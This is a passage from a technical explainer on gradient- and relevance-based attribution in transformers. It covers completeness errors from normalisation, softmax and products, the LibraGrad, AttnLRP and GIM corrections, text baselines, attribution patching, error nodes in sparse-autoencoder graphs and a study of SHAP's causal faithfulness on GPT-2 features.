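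Products cause the opposite error, as with x₁x₂, where gradient times input summed to twice the output. Attention scores are also products, of a query and a key that both come from the same input. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the product is 180 but gradient times input totals 360.

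The softmax is not homogeneous, meaning that scaling its inputs doesn't scale its outputs by the same factor. When all N of its inputs are zero, it returns 1/N for each, which Achtibat and colleagues compare to a hidden bias term. Smooth gates such as GELU are only roughly homogeneous because they multiply a signal by a number that depends on the signal.

*LibraGrad* measured the combined effect on seven large vision transformers as the average gap between the output and the sum of the attribution scores. The gap was 8.3 for gradient times input and 11.0 for full gradients. Full gradients include a share for every explicit bias term, so missing bias shares can't explain the gap. Srinivas and Fleuret's implicit bias terms would close it by definition, but nearly the whole logit would then count as a constant at the final normalisation layer.

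Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero should be complete, but with 50 steps their completeness gap was 6.2. The example shows how this can happen. On the path from (0, 0) to (3, 4), the logit is almost exactly 2 everywhere except very close to the origin, where ε lets it rise from 0. Fifty evenly spaced steps can miss the only part of the path where the logit changes. *LibraGrad* proves that no fixed number of steps avoids the problem in general.

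### Freezing parts of the backward pass

In the example, the remedy is to treat the divisor, 5, as a constant when computing the slopes. The slopes are then (0.4, 0.2), and the scores are (1.2, 0.8), which sum to 2.

*LibraGrad* makes four changes of this kind. They affect only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same:

- In normalisation layers, it holds the standard deviation constant.
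- In attention layers, it holds the softmax weights constant, so credit flows only through the values.
- In activations such as GELU, it holds the gate constant.
- Where the network multiplies two branches, it halves the slope through each.

With these changes, full gradients had a gap of 0.0 on all seven models. The maps also scored higher in a deletion test, where a higher score means the predictions break down sooner.

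| Method | Ordinary slopes | *LibraGrad* slopes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 30.7 | 45.1 |
| Full gradients plus every layer's activations | 40.6 | 64.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.1 | – |
| Random ranking | 25.4 | – |

An ablation study on one model in *LibraGrad* suggests that the improvement came from using gradients that normalisation doesn't cancel, although the paper attributes it to completeness. The best method scored 71.7 with all the changes in place. Without the normalisation change it scored 49.9, hardly better than the 48.0 it scored with ordinary gradients. Dropping the bias shares, which also breaks completeness, only lowered the score to 71.5, so an exact sum added almost nothing to the ranking.

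### Relevance rules for attention

Attention weights determine which tokens the model reads from. If an attribution method holds these weights constant, inputs get no credit for their effect on them. Achtibat and colleagues therefore pass relevance through the weights as well.

Their method, AttnLRP, uses the epsilon rule for linear layers and adds three rules. Relevance passes through a normalisation layer unchanged, which is equivalent to freezing the divisor. A product of two signals splits its relevance equally between them. For the softmax, the input xᵢ receives

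xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σ Rⱼ)

where sᵢ is the i-th weight and the R's are the relevances of the weights. A hidden constant absorbs the rest.

Suppose an attention layer reads two values, 4 and 2, with scores of 1 each. The weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and the output is 2 + 1 = 3. If the output's relevance is also 3, the equal split sends 1 and 0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the weights. The softmax rule then gives the two scores 0.25 and −0.25, and the constant absorbs 1.5, so half of the relevance never reaches the tokens. If the weights were frozen, the values would receive 2 and 1, which sum to 3.

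This helps to explain why AttnLRP had an average gap of 13.6 in *LibraGrad*'s completeness test, larger than that of gradient times input. Explicit bias terms also absorb relevance. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AttnLRP, because the test counted the bias shares of full gradients but not the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to constants by design.

Returning the constant's share to the inputs can be worse. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides it equally among them at both the softmax and the normalisation layers. An attention score of exactly zero then receives relevance, and the next propagation step divides by that zero. Achtibat and colleagues show the result for a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. Under AttnLRP, relevances stayed between −4 and 4, but under equal division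 they reached about 10¹⁵ and the map looked like random noise.

The table shows AttnLRP's results on language models. The first two columns give the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer to a question.

| Method | LLaMa 2, film reviews | LLaMa 2, next word | Mixtral, question answering |
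|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| Attention weights combined with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 |
| LRP with frozen attention weights | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 |

The last column is based on the assumption that the model used only the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not quite true. AttnLRP also does better than frozen weights in the other columns, which don't rely on that assumption. Its advantage is less clear on vision transformers. In *LibraGrad*'s deletion test, AttnLRP scored 44.9, practically the same as the 45.1 for gradient times input with frozen attention weights.

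Edin and colleagues tested which corrections matter in language models. Their method, GIM, freezes the divisor in normalisation layers, halves the slopes of products and modifies the slope of the softmax. On yes-or-no questions with a small Llama model, removing the tokens GIM ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.69 on their scale. The drop was 0.36 without the normalisation freeze, 0.45 without the halving and 0.68 without the softmax change. With AttnLRP, which shares the first two corrections, the drop was 0.66.

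These rules have become fairly standard. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also passes relevance unchanged through activation functions, and notes that some early implementations didn't propagate it through the feed-forward layers. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses similar rules for models that take both images and text.

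### An exact linear account of one prediction

If we freeze every nonlinear part of a language model at its current value, only linear steps remain. Golden does this for the divisors, the attention weights and one branch of each gated product. Multiplying the remaining steps together gives one matrix per token:

y = Σ Jᵢ(x) · xᵢ

where xᵢ is the embedding of token i and y is the final vector from which the model computes its logits. On models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the sum reproduced y with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ at ordinary precision and 10⁻³ at half precision. No constant remains, because the linear layers have no bias terms.

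This resembles the linear form of a ReLU network, but Golden's matrix is exact only at the one input, while a ReLU network's matrix holds throughout a region. Its entries also don't show how the output would respond to a change in the input. In the example with h = (3, 4), the frozen slopes are (0.4, 0.2), which would suggest that raising the second number by 1 raises the logit by 0.2. Instead, the logit falls from 2 to 1.89, because the larger divisor shrinks the first number's contribution. The ordinary slope, −0.12, has the right sign. Frozen slopes measure contributions, so sensitivity has to be measured with ordinary slopes.

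Scores that sum exactly to the output aren't unique either. For a product x₁x₂ at (3, 1), freezing x₁ gives the scores (0, 3), freezing x₂ gives (3, 0), and halving both slopes gives (1.5, 1.5). All three sum to the output of 3. Golden freezes one branch of the gated product in Llama's feed-forward layers, while *LibraGrad* halves the slopes through both branches. The two methods can therefore give different token scores for the same prediction, even when both are calculated correctly.

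### Baselines for text

The all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues used for text relies on unimportant words having small embeddings. Normalisation undermines that reasoning. If a model normalises each embedding before its first attention layer, an embedding shrunk to 1% of its size gives that layer the same input as the original. Moving along the path from zero therefore doesn't fade a word in gradually, whereas it does for a photograph.

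The baseline can also be the embedding of a padding token, but models usually learn to ignore padding, so this embedding may have no learned meaning. Some models, such as BERT, have a mask token that stands for a missing word. This is close to what a baseline should represent, but models trained only to predict the next word generally don't have one. The average of all embeddings is another possible baseline, but it doesn't correspond to any word. A replacement token is a real word, so the model can process it normally, but the scores then explain the choice of the original word over that particular replacement.

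If h = (3, 4) in the normalisation example is the embedding of the only token in the input, completeness requires that token's score to be 2 minus the logit at the baseline. The score therefore depends directly on the choice of baseline.

| Baseline | Logit at the baseline | Score of the token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero, (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| The same embedding at a tenth of its size, (0.3, 0.4) | 2 | 0 |
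| An average embedding, (1, 1) | 2.12 | −0.12 |
| A replacement word, (0, 5) | 1 | 1 |

The first two baselines are close together but give completely different scores, because nearly all of the change happens next to the origin.

The tests on real models provide more evidence about methods than about baselines. Edin and colleagues used the embedding of a whitespace token as GIM's baseline throughout, so their results can't show whether a mask or an average would have done better. The results do show that integrated gradients can be unreliable on text. With the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, removing the tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.46 to 0.67 on six datasets. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the drop was at most 0.03 on five of the six. Achtibat and colleagues did compare two filler values, but for images, and found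 that KernelSHAP on a vision transformer was more faithful with a filler of 0.5 than with 0.

### Attribution patching

Researchers also attribute outputs to parts inside a model, such as attention heads, to find the circuit responsible for a behaviour. In activation patching, they run the model on one prompt, replace a part's activation with its value from another prompt and measure how the output changes. Testing every connection this way takes one run per connection, and Edin and colleagues point out that large models have billions of them.

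Attribution patching estimates all these effects from two forward runs and one backward pass:

score = (a − ã) · ∂z/∂a

where a is the activation on the original prompt and ã is the replacement. This is gradient times the difference between input and baseline, with ã as the baseline. Setting ã to zero gives gradient times activation. Other common choices are the part's mean activation over many prompts and its activation on one specific prompt.

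The small network from earlier sections, ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 1, shows the effect of the choice of baseline. At (3, 1) the hidden unit's activation is 3, and the output's slope with respect to it is 1. The baseline activation can be the mean over the two references (0, 0) and (2, 2), where the activations are 0 and 4, or the activation at (2, 2) alone, with (2, 2) serving as the second prompt.

| Replacement | Replacement activation | Score of the hidden unit |
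|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 3 |
| Mean over the two references | 2 | 1 |
| Activation at (2, 2) | 4 | −1 |

Each score is the exact effect of its replacement because the output is the activation plus 1. As with inputs, changing only the baseline can change a part's score from positive to negative.

Zero isn't necessarily a neutral baseline inside a network. If an attention head contributes roughly the same vector to every prompt, later layers may rely on that vector like a bias term, and replacing the head's output with zero measures the effect of losing it. Replacing the output with its mean across prompts keeps the constant vector. Using activations from a second prompt as the baseline cancels everything the two prompts have in common, which makes the comparison precise but also hides components that are necessary for both prompts and behave the same way in each.

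*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, includes replacements from a second prompt, mean replacements and "optimal" replacements, which are constants chosen to disturb the model as little as possible. On its test of how well a circuit preserves the model's performance, Edin and colleagues' GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with integrated gradients and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. All three methods used replacements from a second prompt, so the difference comes from how they compute the slopes. On a second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM did about as well as attribution patching with integrated gradients.

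Part of GIM's correction deals with redundancy in attention. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0. If we remove either of the first two positions, the softmax shifts its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. The output's slope with respect to each of their attention scores is therefore zero, although removing both positions would change the output. GIM computes the softmax's slopes as if the weights were more evenly spread, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is right only if the change being studied would affect those scores together.

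*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also replaces ordinary slopes, using the relevance-based method RelP instead of integrated gradients. It points out that, with a single step, one version of integrated gradients in *MIB*'s software takes its slopes at the second prompt instead of the original. In the small network, the unit is off at a second input of (0, 0), so both features would score 0. With slopes from the original input, they would score 3 and 2.

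### Bias and error terms in attribution graphs

An attribution graph links the parts of a model by how much each contributes to the next. The parts are often features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a hidden vector as a sum of a few directions, one for each active feature:

h = Σ aᵢdᵢ + c + e

Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, c is the autoencoder's bias term and e is the error, the part of h that the autoencoder does not reproduce.

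Suppose h is (3, 4) again, and two features supply (2, 0) and (0, 3). If c is (1, 0), the error is (0, 1). With the frozen slopes (0.4, 0.2), the features contribute 0.8 and 0.6 to the logit, the bias term contributes 0.4, and the error contributes 0.2. The total is 2, but a graph that showed only the features would account for 1.4 of this.

Graphs of this kind usually give the error its own node, which has outgoing links but no incoming ones. A bias term can also have a node. If the graph leaves it out, the links into a feature sum to the feature's total minus the bias term. Tracing a prediction backwards stops at either kind of node, because neither has a cause within the graph.

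The autoencoder's bias term is the same for every prompt, but the error changes with the prompt and may contain information that the model uses. The error node is whatever makes the sum exact, much like the implicit bias term of a tanh unit, so an exact sum doesn't show how much of the computation the features capture. The share of the computation that passes through error nodes is more informative.

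### SHAP on sparse features

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether attributions for autoencoder features predict what happens when someone changes those features. They used GPT-2 Small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features and sentences from film reviews. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict a review's sentiment from the features, then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times the difference from the baseline.

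About 87% of the feature values were zero. With a baseline of zero, every inactive feature would score zero, so Xie and Al-Moubayed used the mean of 100 training examples as the baseline for the two gradient methods and the same examples as the background for SHAP. This gives inactive features a score for being absent. For example, if a feature has an activation of 2 in 13% of sentences and 0 in the rest, its mean is 0.26. With a slope of 1, it scores 1.74 when active and −0.26 when inactive.

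One study measured causal effects by changing one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and recording the change in the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "awful". It compared each result with a run in which the autoencoder reconstructed the hidden vector with no feature changed, so that the autoencoder's error didn't count as an effect of the feature.

On the neural classifier, the three methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. When the researchers increased each of 116 features in turn, the size of its average SHAP score had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the effect. The signs did not help predict the effects, with a correlation of −0.16 that was not statistically significant. In repeated tests on random sets of 20 features, none of the 150 correlations remained significant after correction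 for multiple testing. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods isn't evidence that they are causally faithful.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is a hard test for SHAP. The scores explain the classifiers, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's own output, and a feature can matter to only one of them. The scores and the ablations also use different baselines. Ablation sets a feature to zero, so removing an inactive feature has no effect, but a mean baseline gives that feature a nonzero score.

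For the linear classifier, the poor result for signs also has a simpler explanation. A feature's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean in the test sentences and its mean in the background. Both sets are random samples from the same data, so this difference is mostly sampling error and its sign is close to random. The classifier's weights, which don't depend on a baseline, predicted the direction of the effects much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

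Scores for individual sentences don't have that problem. Among features that were active in a sentence, the sentence's own SHAP scores correlated at 0.14 with the direction of the ablation effects for the linear classifier, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores did at least as well for the size of the effects, with correlations of 0.29 for the linear classifier and 0.37 for the neural one, compared with 0.20 and 0.08 for the sentence scores.

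In a final test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made known changes to sentences, either appending a short clause with a sentiment word or deleting the only sentiment word. They then checked whether the scores could identify the features whose activations had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so removing the word usually did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect.
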